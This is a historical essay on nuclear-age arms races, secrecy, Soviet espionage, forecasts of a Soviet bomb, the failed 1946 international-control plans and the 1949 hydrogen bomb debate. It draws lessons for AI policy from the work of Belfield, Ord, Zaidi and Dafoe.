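In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, used the German bomb and the missile gap to warn people who worry about AI. In both cases, he argues, some of the cleverest and best-intentioned people of their time believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy for the survival of their country. They therefore called for an all-out national effort and joined it. The enemy was not racing, so they mainly brought a dangerous technology forward. Belfield guesses that the Manhattan Project hastened nuclear weapons by perhaps a decade and the missile scare hastened ICBMs by around five years. He fears that AI researchers will make the same mistake about China and support a crash national project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

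He emphasises the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, a research organisation close to the Air Force. Ellsberg and his colleagues were so convinced of the danger that he and another young analyst declined to join RAND's generous pension scheme, thinking they were unlikely to live long enough to collect. In 1961 Ellsberg learned that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs. He concluded that it had passed up its only chance of a disarming first strike, so it probably did not have the aims he had assumed.

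Belfield draws three lessons. People should check that a rival is really racing before they start racing, they should be suspicious when officials insist on secrecy, and experts should remember that a project cannot succeed without them.

His estimates of the time lost are weaker than the rest of his argument. American engineers attempted their first ICBM test in June 1957, before Sputnik, so the scare better explains how many missiles the United States built than why it built them. His estimate of a decade for the bomb is also very uncertain. Britain had decided by 1941 that a bomb was feasible and might have built one after the war, but the Soviet programme learned so much from American and British work that it would have been much slower without it. The four missiles also don't prove that Soviet leaders were peaceful, since they were working hard on a better missile and already had 250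 to 300 launchers for shorter-range ones, most of them within reach of Western Europe.

The main reply is that people have to act on what they know at the time. The historian Vince Houghton, in his dissertation on American atomic intelligence, calls his first chapter "A Reasonable Fear". The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes the missile estimates as "reasonable, although erroneous", but the agency is judging its own work. In 1939 a German bomb looked quite possible, and it would have been appalling if only Hitler had one. Even a small chance of that could justify a large programme. Belfield accepts much of this, and writes that the scientists were arguably right to join, given what they knew.

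This reply justifies starting a programme better than it justifies continuing one. A government that spends a fortune because of a ten percent risk should also spend a little on checking whether the risk is still ten percent. The Allies hardly tried to check on Germany until late 1944, and they continued their own programme after learning that the risk had fallen. The United States likewise continued its missile build-up in 1961 after discovering that it was far ahead.

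Between these two scares, however, Americans made the opposite mistake and thought the Soviet atomic bomb was further away than it was. A rule of always doubting that a rival is racing would have made this mistake worse. The best lesson from Belfield's cases is probably that information about a rival is very valuable, whether or not it shows that the rival is racing.

### What the spies obtained

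American secrecy failed against the Soviet Union. By Ord's account, Soviet intelligence had a summary of Britain's MAUD report by September 1941, about as early as the American scientists did. It learned in early 1942 that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb, and in March 1943 that a reactor could run on natural uranium and make plutonium for bombs. By March 1945 it knew of implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with explosives. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs supplied a very detailed description of the implosion bomb. One Soviet participant later estimated that the spies delivered 10,000 typewritten pages in all.

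Some of the most useful secrets were very short. Soviet physicists had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, and had calculated in 1940 that such a reactor would need enriched uranium. Once they heard that the Allies were using natural uranium, they tried other arrangements and found the lattice almost immediately. Another short secret was that a bomb was feasible. Ord compares the decision to build one to an auction in which even the losing bidders pay, because a government could spend a fortune on a bomb and still not have enough time or money to finish it. A government that knew a bomb was feasible could invest with much more confidence, and the United States revealed this to everyone by bombing Hiroshima.

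Even careful censors revealed secrets. Groves commissioned a public history of the project, the Smyth Report, to set out what scientists could and could not discuss. It appeared on 12 August 1945, and the first edition contained a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and suppress the chain reaction. The editors deleted the sentence from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and realised that the subject must be important.

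Ord gives the usual estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes prefers two, mainly because Soviet physicists would otherwise have learned about plutonium only in August 1945. This is plausible, but the Soviet project was also short of uranium, and spies could not supply tonnes of ore. The project's head, Igor Kurchatov, thought that uranium captured in Germany brought his first plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

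Ord wrote his study of the bomb partly for people who work on AI. He uses the espionage to criticise the suggestion that a careful group should get ahead in building powerful AI, then use its lead to work on safety just before the most dangerous stage. He argues that because major ideas leaked within two months to two years even under security as strict as that of Los Alamos, rivals would be close behind and the group would have almost no time for that safety work. He concludes that safety research has to proceed alongside the rest of the development. He admits that only the Soviet Union spied this successfully, and that it had unusual advantages, including sympathisers who did not want to be paid.

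The nuclear case supports part of Ord's argument. The Soviet Union had a good description of the American bomb in 1945 but did not explode its own until 1949, because it still had to find uranium and build the plants. A leaked idea erodes a lead quickly only if the rival already has the means to use it. So Ord's warning about AI depends on how far behind the rival is in chips, engineers and money. His conclusion is still prudent, since a group that plans to use its lead to work on safety cannot know in advance how long that lead will last.

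### Groves's forecast and the uranium trust

In September 1944 Bush and Conant told Stimson that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Groves told the Interim Committee in 1945 that the Soviets would need twenty years. The first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima.

| Date | Forecaster | Time to a Soviet bomb |
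|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | 3 or 4 years |
| Spring 1945 | Groves | 20 years |
| September 1945 | Groves | 7–10 years with normal effort |
| October 1945 | Groves | 5–20 years |
| October 1945 | Szilard | 6 years |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15–20 years if in complete secrecy |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years |
| October 1946 | The CIA's forerunner | Between 1950 and 1953 |
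| September 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

Most of these forecasts of a Soviet bomb come from *How Long Until Armageddon?* by the historian Michael Gordin. He points out that "five years" stayed a popular estimate throughout the period, and that people who gave it in 1945 were still giving it in 1947. Few forecasters explained whether they meant a first test, a working reactor or a stockpile. The CIA notes that its forerunner had very little evidence for its 1946 estimate, which analysts barely changed until the Soviet test.

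Gordin also finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer forecasts and were further from the truth. Bush and Conant were exceptions, since few people knew more than they did. But Groves knew something about the uranium supply that most of his critics did not, because he ran the Combined Development Trust, the joint uranium-buying body. In December 1945 he reported in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust* (1945) that the countries in the trust controlled 97 percent of the uranium output of producing countries. He thought the Soviet Union could hardly compete without ore.

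The same memorandum contained the weak point in his forecast. The trust's countries held only 35 percent of the large, low-grade deposits that somebody might develop if cost were no object, and the Soviet Union and Argentina had the rest. Groves thought Soviet ore would probably stay in the ground "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". Stalin did disregard them, sending prospectors across Central Asia, forcing an impoverished population to pay for the programme and taking factories from Eastern Europe. Gordin thinks the shortage of uranium did slow the Soviet project, so Groves was right about the obstacles but underestimated what a dictator would do to overcome them. Groves also seems to have left Soviet spying out of his calculations, though he knew more about it than anyone.

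Other people could not easily challenge Groves. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that he won arguments by pointing to his opponents' ignorance, and that secrecy rules stifled Bush, Conant and Szilard when they disagreed about Soviet access to ore. The trust was kept secret from Congress and the public, but a spy, probably the British diplomat Donald Maclean, had told Moscow in February 1945 that the Allies were cornering the market.

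Truman did hear the other view from Robert Patterson, who succeeded Stimson in September 1945. In a memorandum that year, published by the State Department, Patterson told him that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in four to twenty years. But the range was so wide that Truman could believe what he liked, and Zaidi and Dafoe attribute his confidence in a long monopoly to Groves. Even in 1948, Groves was assuring magazine readers that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and skilled people to match the Manhattan Project, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014).

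### War plans and the spy scare

Secrecy also kept American officers from knowing how weak their arsenal was. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a war plan of January 1946 that listed 17 Soviet cities as targets. The planners assumed they would need 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven (the official count given later is nine). None of the bombers' planned bases had the pits needed to load atomic bombs. The planners did not know for certain when they would be allowed to use the weapons, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, complained that Groves was withholding intelligence from them.

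A government in this position can overestimate its own strength as badly as it misjudges its enemy's. If officials think they have a large arsenal and a twenty-year lead, they have little reason to concede much in negotiations. The public had even less information, and its guesses were no more consistent. In September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, but 90 percent thought the United States could not keep it for long. By October 1947 around 60 percent believed that the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity.

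In February 1946 newspapers broke the story of Soviet atomic spies in Canada and the United States. The news strengthened the people in charge of security, even though it meant that their system had failed. Support for international control fell, and support for the War Department's May–Johnson bill rose. Even scientists became less willing to speak up for international control, as rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate the staff at Oak Ridge. Groves may have leaked the story himself, though the source could also have been in the FBI or the Justice Department. He later played down the importance of the spying.

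The scare had this effect partly because outsiders could not tell how much the spies had taken. Someone who knew what was secret could call for more protection without having to show that it would work. Groves also questioned the reliability of people who disagreed with him, including Bohr, Oppenheimer and Szilard. They could not answer fully without discussing classified information.

### The case for secrecy

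Some of the secrecy was worthwhile. The Smyth Report left out implosion, which the Soviet Union learned about from spies at Los Alamos such as Klaus Fuchs. Most countries had no such spies and had to work it out for themselves. Ord thinks that even the published report would have greatly helped many other programmes, so the details it omitted probably had some value too. It is hard to say how many years the secrecy delayed other countries, because the cost of the plants also held them back. The physicists' attempt to withhold fission results had a similar aim but probably a smaller effect.

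Secrets kept inside the government did most of the damage to American judgement, and they did little to slow the Soviet Union. The United States hid the size of its stockpile from the officers who planned to use it, and its guesses about Soviet uranium from the few cleared scientists who could have criticised them. Neither was necessary to keep bomb designs secret.

Secrecy can also help rivals to cooperate. Zaidi and Dafoe note that a government may make a friendly offer in private that its own public would punish, especially if the other side refused. They cite Richard Nixon's approach to China and the secret Israeli-Palestinian talks in Oslo. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones, and both governments kept quiet about it to stop the war from growing. In October 1962, Kennedy helped to end the Cuban missile crisis by privately promising to remove American missiles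 from Turkey. He would have found that much harder to offer in public, with congressional elections less than two weeks away and NATO allies watching for signs that he would trade away their defences.

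## The attempt at international control, 1944 to 1946

Niels Bohr escaped from German-occupied Denmark in 1943 and then advised the scientists at Los Alamos. By 1944 he believed that the United States and Britain should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project before they used the weapon, and then start talks on international control. In the 1940s, this term meant putting nuclear materials and plants under an international authority, or under binding rules with inspection. The United States did not offer the Soviet Union a full plan of this kind until June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima.

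### Bohr's case for telling Stalin early

Bohr's argument was mostly about timing. The Soviet Union was still an ally and would learn about the bomb sooner or later. Soviet leaders might take the news as a sign of good faith if their allies told them before the weapon was finished, but if they learned of it from an explosion, they would conclude that their allies had hidden it for a reason. Telling them early would also carry little risk, because the allies could say that the project existed without explaining how to build a bomb.

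Bohr was much vaguer about what should follow. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, his July 1944 memorandum to Roosevelt called for a complete exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security", but did not explain how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to existing plants and ore. His final goal was also far more demanding than his first step, because it would have required Stalin to open up one of the most closed countries in the world.

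Churchill saw Bohr in May 1944 and was hostile. Roosevelt saw him in August and was so friendly that Bohr thought he had made an impression. But Roosevelt rarely disagreed with visitors to their faces, and the meeting mainly made him wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. When the two leaders rejected Bohr's idea at Hyde Park that September, they also agreed to have him watched in case he leaked information to the Russians. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Bohr had received a letter from the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza inviting him to Moscow, but he had shown it to British security officers before he replied.

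The secret Churchill was protecting had already leaked. Soviet spies had reported both projects by early 1942, so Stalin learned from his allies' silence only that they did not want him to know. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told him only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

If approached earlier, Stalin might have asked for the designs, and a refusal would have caused a quarrel. He might also have built a bomb anyway. But the Soviet programme was still small in 1944, and it became a top priority only after Hiroshima. If any offer could have influenced Stalin, it was probably one made before then. The approach Bohr suggested would have told him very little he did not already know.

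### Stimson's memorandum

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, took longer to reach a similar view. In December 1944 he advised Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union nothing without getting something substantial in return, such as a freer political system. In July 1945 he still wanted to make Soviet liberalisation a condition of cooperation. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a complete misunderstanding of what Soviet leaders wanted. By September Stimson had realised that Stalin would never accept this condition and had become more worried about the bomb itself.

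In a memorandum of 11 September 1945, ten days before he retired, Stimson told Truman that relations with the Soviet Union might be badly damaged if the United States negotiated with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip". He wrote that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". He proposed that the United States approach the Soviet Union directly, after talking to Britain. Under his plan, the three countries would stop making bombs, the United States would lock away the ones it had, and none of them would use one unless all three agreed. The West would also share the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

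Stimson did not explain how anyone would detect or punish cheating. When the cabinet discussed the memorandum on 21 September, some members thought he wanted to hand the bomb to the Soviets. It was his last day in office, so he had little time to correct them. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that retirement made him bolder, since he could leave a legacy at little risk to himself. They advise people who want ambitious agreements to look for allies among officials who are about to leave. But such allies, like Stimson, cannot stay to defend what they propose.

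James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, came to support international control for a more practical reason. He had hoped the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with, but in the autumn of 1945 he found that it did not. In December he took a plan based on Vannevar Bush's ideas to Moscow, where Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly created it in January 1946. The United States still had no detailed proposal to negotiate with, so Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare one. He did this partly to keep Congress from controlling atomic policy.

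### Why inspection alone looked too weak

Acheson's committee gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large government power company, chaired the group. Three others were executives, one each from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric. The fifth was Robert Oppenheimer, who taught the rest nuclear physics and wrote much of the text. After seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They had started with the same idea as most people, a ban on bombs enforced by inspectors, and the report explains why they gave it up.

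The main trouble was that peaceful and military programmes use much the same mines and plants. Suppose a treaty lets a country run a reactor for power but forbids it to put the plutonium in bombs. The reactor itself would be legal, so an inspector would have to establish what its owners intended to do with the plutonium. Inspectors would have to judge intentions in the same way at every stage from the mine onwards.

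Inspection would also take many capable people. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the meters. Few good scientists would want to spend their careers as policemen. Yet the inspectors would need to know as much as the people they inspected, because they could not search for a type of factory they had never heard of. They would also be foreigners with special privileges, prying into industrial secrets and questioning officials of every rank. The consultants expected bribes, threats and false accusations, and thought that Americans would resent such inspectors as much as anyone.

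The inspectors might even make governments more suspicious. Each country would keep its own plants and know that its rivals had theirs, and a government that suspected a rival of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

### What the Authority would own

The consultants' answer was to make the dangerous activities themselves illegal for any country, whatever their purpose. A new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would do all of them:

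- It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and would run the mines and refineries. (A reactor can turn thorium into bomb material, but only with the help of uranium.)
- It would own every enrichment plant and every reactor that made plutonium.
- It would be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives, so that nobody else would be first to find an easier way to make a bomb.

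Countries and companies could do everything else, including using radioactive materials in medicine and running small research reactors and some power stations. They would lease their nuclear fuel from the Authority.

This made violations much easier to identify. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's uranium mine is a violation, and nobody has to prove what the ore is for. Barnard and colleagues compared an illegal mine to a red light. They admitted that a country might hide a mine, but thought it could not hide everything it needed to turn ore into a worthwhile number of bombs. They also expected the Authority to attract better people than an inspectorate could, because its staff would be developing a new industry. These staff would learn what was going on in each country by working there.

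The scheme depended on uranium being scarce. The consultants believed that rich deposits occurred only in special geological conditions, which would limit the area the Authority had to search. They did not claim that this would always be true, and they wanted a system that would work for ten or twenty years and that the Authority could adjust.

### Spreading the plants

A country could seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, so the consultants proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries in what they called a strategic balance. This could not rule out a country using seized plants to build bombs, but the others would know at once what it intended and could start from roughly the same point, with similar plants on their own territory.

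However, the United States already had the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the Soviet Union had nothing like them. To create a balance, the Authority would have had to build plants in or near the Soviet Union that could make material for bombs. If the agreement then collapsed, the Soviet Union would be years closer to a bomb than if it had never joined. American critics could reasonably object to that risk. Without such plants, though, the Soviet Union would have been giving up its own programme while the world's only bomb plants stayed in the United States.

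### The mistake about denatured fuel

The consultants could let countries run power stations only because they thought the Authority could "denature" the fuel by mixing in another isotope of the same element, so that the fuel would still work in a reactor but not in a bomb. A country could not remove the unwanted isotope by ordinary chemistry. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a country that took the fuel from one of these power stations would need two or three years to make a small number of bombs.

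The idea was partly sound for uranium. Uranium-235 diluted with enough uranium-238 will not explode, though a country with an enrichment plant can separate the two again. The idea was mostly wrong for plutonium. The natural choice for diluting plutonium-239 is plutonium-240, which constantly gives off neutrons. These tend to start the chain reaction too early, so the bomb blows itself apart before much of the plutonium has split. But even a crude bomb that failed in this way could explode with the force of about a thousand tons of TNT, and better designs can avoid the problem. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from what it called reactor-grade plutonium, although it has not published the exact mixture.

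People doubted denaturing from the start. According to a Department of State press release issued twelve days after the report's publication (*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946), General Groves had gathered leading scientists from the bomb project to judge how much safety denaturing provided. The next day's *New York Times* headline, which Zaidi and Dafoe cite, was "Denaturing Guard on Atom Not Sure". The consultants had written that a country could remove the added isotope with enough effort and that new discoveries might make denatured fuel dangerous.

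The mistake did not ruin the whole plan, since the Authority would still have owned the mines and the enrichment plants. But the Authority would have had to own or closely guard many more of the power stations. Even with denaturing, the consultants expected about half of all nuclear power to come from the Authority's own reactors. Governments would have found it harder to accept a foreign body that controlled nearly all nuclear power.

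### The Baruch and Gromyko plans

In March 1946 Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch knew little about atomic energy, but Congress and conservatives trusted him. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and got the power to change it. He presented his plan to the United Nations commission on 14 June, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with his own. The table compares both plans with the consultants' report, largely following the summaries by Zaidi and Dafoe.

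| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | The Authority takes over ore, then plants, then weapons research; the United States releases information in stages | A survey of uranium resources comes first and American disarmament last | A ban and the destruction of all bombs come first; two committees then work on information and compliance |
| Security Council veto | Not discussed | No veto over punishment | The veto stays |
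| Punishment | Other countries decide how to respond to a warning | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack | Each country punishes violations under its own laws |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up at an unspecified date; their fate is left open | The United States stops production and disposes of its bombs once controls are working | Owners destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
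| Inspection | Mostly a search for uranium, with light checks on licensed reactors | The Authority runs dangerous plants and inspects or licenses the rest, including private mines | No detailed system |

Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which let any of the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, block its decisions. He argued that a treaty was worthless if a violator could veto its own punishment. Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann thought the veto made little difference, because the only serious way to punish a great power was to go to war with it, and a veto would not stop countries that were willing to do that. But Baruch had told the American public that it was essential to deny violators a veto, so he found it hard to compromise.

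The Soviet Union had its own reason to care about the veto, because the United States could count on a majority of votes in the United Nations. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised Gromyko's delegation, warned that any international authority would probably be American in practice. The authority would own mines and plants inside the Soviet Union, and without a veto, other countries could outvote the Soviet government on how the authority used them.

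### Who would take the first risk

The two plans differed most in which country would be exposed if the process broke down halfway. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would begin by revealing its uranium deposits. If the agreement then failed, the United States would still have its bombs and would know much more about where to aim them. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs within three months, before anyone had set up a way to find out what the Soviet Union was building. If that agreement failed, the United States would have lost its arsenal without learning the Soviet Union's secrets.

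Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made this criticism of the American plan in a letter to Truman in July 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Wallace wanted his government to commit to disarming at set times or in return for specified Soviet actions, rather than whenever it chose. The letter became public in September, and Truman dismissed Wallace that month after a dispute over his speech on policy toward the Soviet Union.

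The American side had deliberately kept this choice open. In its covering letter to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs either when it proposed the plan or when the Authority started work. The committee estimated that the facts needed just to discuss the plan might save a capable rival up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. The United States would reveal bomb designs last. But the consultants, Barnard and colleagues, wrote in the report's passage on the transition that nearly everything behind the American lead would be gone once the plan was in full operation.

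The two sides were also risking different things. The United States had only a handful of bombs, and if it had destroyed them, it would still have known how to make them. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were, so he had probably overestimated what he would be giving up. The American lead came from the plants that could make more bombs. The Soviet Union's main protection was secrecy, which it could not get back once lost. If American officers learned the location of a Soviet plant, they would still know it after the agreement collapsed.

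The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, describe a general form of this problem. A country will not disarm unless it can verify that its rival has disarmed too, but allowing that much inspection may make the rival easier to attack. Better scheduling can ease part of this problem. For instance, the United States could have halted production on the day the uranium survey began. But scheduling would not have resolved Stalin's objection to letting foreigners inspect the Soviet Union at all.

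### The vote of December 1946

Neither side changed its position much over the next six months. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in July, the first of them 17 days after Baruch's speech. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the American plan let the United States continue making bombs while other countries submitted to control. In October Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, arrived in New York sounding conciliatory, then attacked both the plan and Baruch personally at the General Assembly.

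Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year. On 30 December 1946 ten countries voted for a report based on his plan, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because twelve countries took part, the vote must have taken place in the Atomic Energy Commission, which consisted of the Security Council's eleven members plus Canada. Accounts differ on this, and Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Council. The commission sent its report to the Council the next day.

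The abstentions mattered even though they did not legally block the plan. It could go no further without the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and a control system without the Soviet Union would have been pointless. The Council asked the commission to continue its work in March 1947. By the middle of that year, even Oppenheimer was urging Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks. The Soviet Union formally vetoed the majority's plan in June 1948, and the commission stopped meeting in 1949.

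Meanwhile, some people considered forcing the Soviet Union to give up the bomb. Several American generals favoured a preventive war. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the United States would bomb Soviet atomic plants unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. Even Bertrand Russell, who released the manifesto of 1955, wanted the United States to threaten war. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, nothing came of this because Americans were tired of war, their government had few bombs and did not know where the Soviet plants were, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response.

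### Why it failed

One explanation is that Baruch spoiled a good plan. His changes on the veto and punishment gave the Soviet Union easy grounds for refusal, and he made little effort to bargain. Most historians think he and his team were content without an agreement because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. But the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would also have let foreigners own mines on Soviet soil and let the United States choose when to disarm. Stalin would have disliked these terms whoever presented them.

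Another explanation is that neither government was serious. In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 his administration was negotiating only for propaganda, and that the Soviet Union also wanted propaganda, along with information about the American programme. This explanation fits the negotiators' conduct in 1946 better than the earlier conduct of American officials. The consultants plainly believed in their plan, and they changed their minds about inspection after studying it, which people writing propaganda have little reason to do.

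The third explanation is that Stalin was determined to have a bomb whatever anyone offered. Historians who have used Soviet sources, including David Holloway, Vladislav Zubok, and Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, strongly support this. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, his secret police chief, in charge of a crash programme. By their account, Stalin had little fear of an arms race and thought he could catch up, or make up the difference with a larger army.

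Stalin made this decision ten months before Baruch's speech, so Baruch's terms cannot have caused it. The timing is better evidence than Gromyko's recollection forty years later, which people quote more often. Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". The second remark suggests that Stalin's resolve depended partly on what he expected from the Americans, but it does not show that he would have stopped if he had expected something else. Zubok speculates that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945, which implies that the man mattered as much as the situation.

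### The lessons Zaidi and Dafoe draw

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote for people thinking about future powerful technologies, including AI. One lesson they draw is that such a radical plan could become official policy. They note that nobody in the 1940s made similar proposals for other weapons, and they attribute this to the shock of the bomb and the sense after a terrible war that ordinary politics had failed. Support was broad but shallow, because it included people who wanted world peace, people who wanted to look peaceful and people who wanted the State Department to run atomic policy. Hard-headed officials gave the idea much of its influence in Washington, but they were quick to abandon it when relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

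Zaidi and Dafoe think scientists were essential, because nobody else could have drafted the consultants' plan, but often unprepared for the politics. George Kennan, a diplomat who specialised in the Soviet Union, found the scientists he met as politically innocent as "six-year-old maidens", and Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after one meeting. The scientists had no response ready when Truman appointed Baruch. They were also busy with the fight for civilian control at home, which the historian Barton Bernstein says took far more of their effort in 1946 than analysing the American plans for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe advise experts to spend more time on politics, even if that leaves less time for research.

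They also warn that trying to cooperate can do harm. Talks might have revealed how few bombs the United States had, or that it was secretly buying up uranium. Byrnes offended Britain and France by dealing directly with Moscow. A government that raises hopes of an agreement may also be blamed if none is reached, which is one reason Baruch cared so much about making the Soviet Union look responsible for the failure.

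Their most important claim is that the plan's failure had more than enough causes, so better-informed and better-organised policymaking would probably not have saved it. They think success would have required something drastic, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, two sides of equal strength, or leaders who worried far more about the distant future.

Stalin's resolve to build a bomb was probably enough on its own to prevent a treaty. American reluctance to disarm before controls were working was probably enough too, since it is hard to imagine two-thirds of the Senate accepting anything close to Gromyko's terms. Baruch's vanity and the quarrel over the veto seem much less important, because the Baruch Plan would probably have failed without them.

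But these causes were linked. American officials were relaxed about an arms race partly because they believed Groves's forecast of a long monopoly, and Stalin wanted a bomb partly because the Americans were keeping theirs. An event that changed one side's mind might have influenced the other. The case is also weaker for 1944 than for 1946, because in 1944 nobody had a bomb to give up and the two countries were still fighting the same enemy.

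The 1946 talks were about whole systems for controlling atomic energy, so they are little evidence of whether Stalin would have accepted a more modest limit. Stimson's proposed halt to bomb-making came closest to such a limit. It would not have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors, which would have removed Stalin's main objection, but the United States would have had no reliable way of knowing whether he was complying.

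## One-sided restraint: the hydrogen bomb and the test moratorium

Stimson had proposed an agreement with the Soviet Union to halt bomb-making. In 1949 most of the government's nuclear advisers went further and urged the United States to give up the hydrogen bomb whatever the Soviet Union did. Whether a state should hold back like this depends on how likely its rival is to hold back too, and on how badly off the state would be if its rival did not.

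### A model of restraint

Suppose two states each decide whether to build a weapon without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the state making the choice.

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | *s* |
| Arm | 3 | 2 |

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* + *s*(1 − *p*) on average, while arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice when *p* is greater than (2 − *s*)/(3 − *s*). If restraining alone is a disaster, with *s* at 0, the state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. This threshold falls to one half at *s* = 1 and one sixth at *s* = 1.8. If *s* reaches 2, restraining alone is no worse than a race, and any chance above zero is enough.

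All this assumes that the state prefers mutual restraint to having the weapon to itself. A state that wants to dominate its rival may not. Suppose arming alone is worth 5 to it and *s* is 0. Restraint is then worth 4*p* and arming 3*p* + 2, so restraint would be the better choice only if *p* were above 2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no amount of reassurance would persuade such a state to hold back.

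In the model, the decision is also final, but real governments can watch each other and change their minds. A state that would spot its rival's weapon early and could catch up quickly loses little by waiting, so *s* is close to 2. A public promise to hold back might also change *p*, since the rival may hold back only if others do.

### The advice of October 1949

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, set off a secret argument in Washington about the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted an effort as large, if necessary, as the one that had produced the first atomic bombs. Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Senator McMahon agreed with him. The commission consulted its nine scientific advisers, eight of whom met on 29 and 30 October with Robert Oppenheimer as chairman.

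The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Once a fission bomb could ignite the fusion fuel, designers could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more deuterium, which was cheap. The committee stressed that nobody could be confident in a design without testing it, so a ban on tests might have served as a ban on the weapon.

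None of the eight supported a crash programme. They objected to the Super because its only special use was to destroy enormous areas, and therefore kill enormous numbers of civilians. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. The same report recommended more work on tactical bombs, studies of how to produce more fissile material, and "boosting", which uses a little fusion to make a fission bomb more efficient.

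Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wrote that the United States should never produce it. They told people who feared a Soviet Super that an American one would not stop the Russians from building theirs, and that if the Russians ever used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. In effect, they were saying that *s* was close to 2. They also hoped that the United States could limit the totality of war "by example", which is a claim about *p*, but they gave no reason to think that Stalin would follow the example.

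Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used even stronger language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their plan was more practical. They wanted the president to say publicly that developing it was wrong and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to do so. The pledge would need no inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test from outside, and the United States would still have its atomic bombs if somebody cheated.

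Fermi and Rabi did not specify what the United States should do if the Soviet Union refused, but the committee's main report describes their commitment as conditional on the Soviet response. Fermi took the same position in 1954, at the hearing that stripped Oppenheimer of his security clearance. He said that "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). If that failed, he thought, the United States should regretfully go ahead.

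According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer testified at the hearing that the committee had told the commission its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. The government's lawyer then read him the line that a super bomb should never be produced, and Oppenheimer conceded that it opposed the whole programme, not just a crash version.

### Truman's decision

The five commissioners split three to two against the Super. Their November memorandum to Truman, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, described a weapon that could obliterate 100 or more square miles. Truman referred the question to a committee of Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal.

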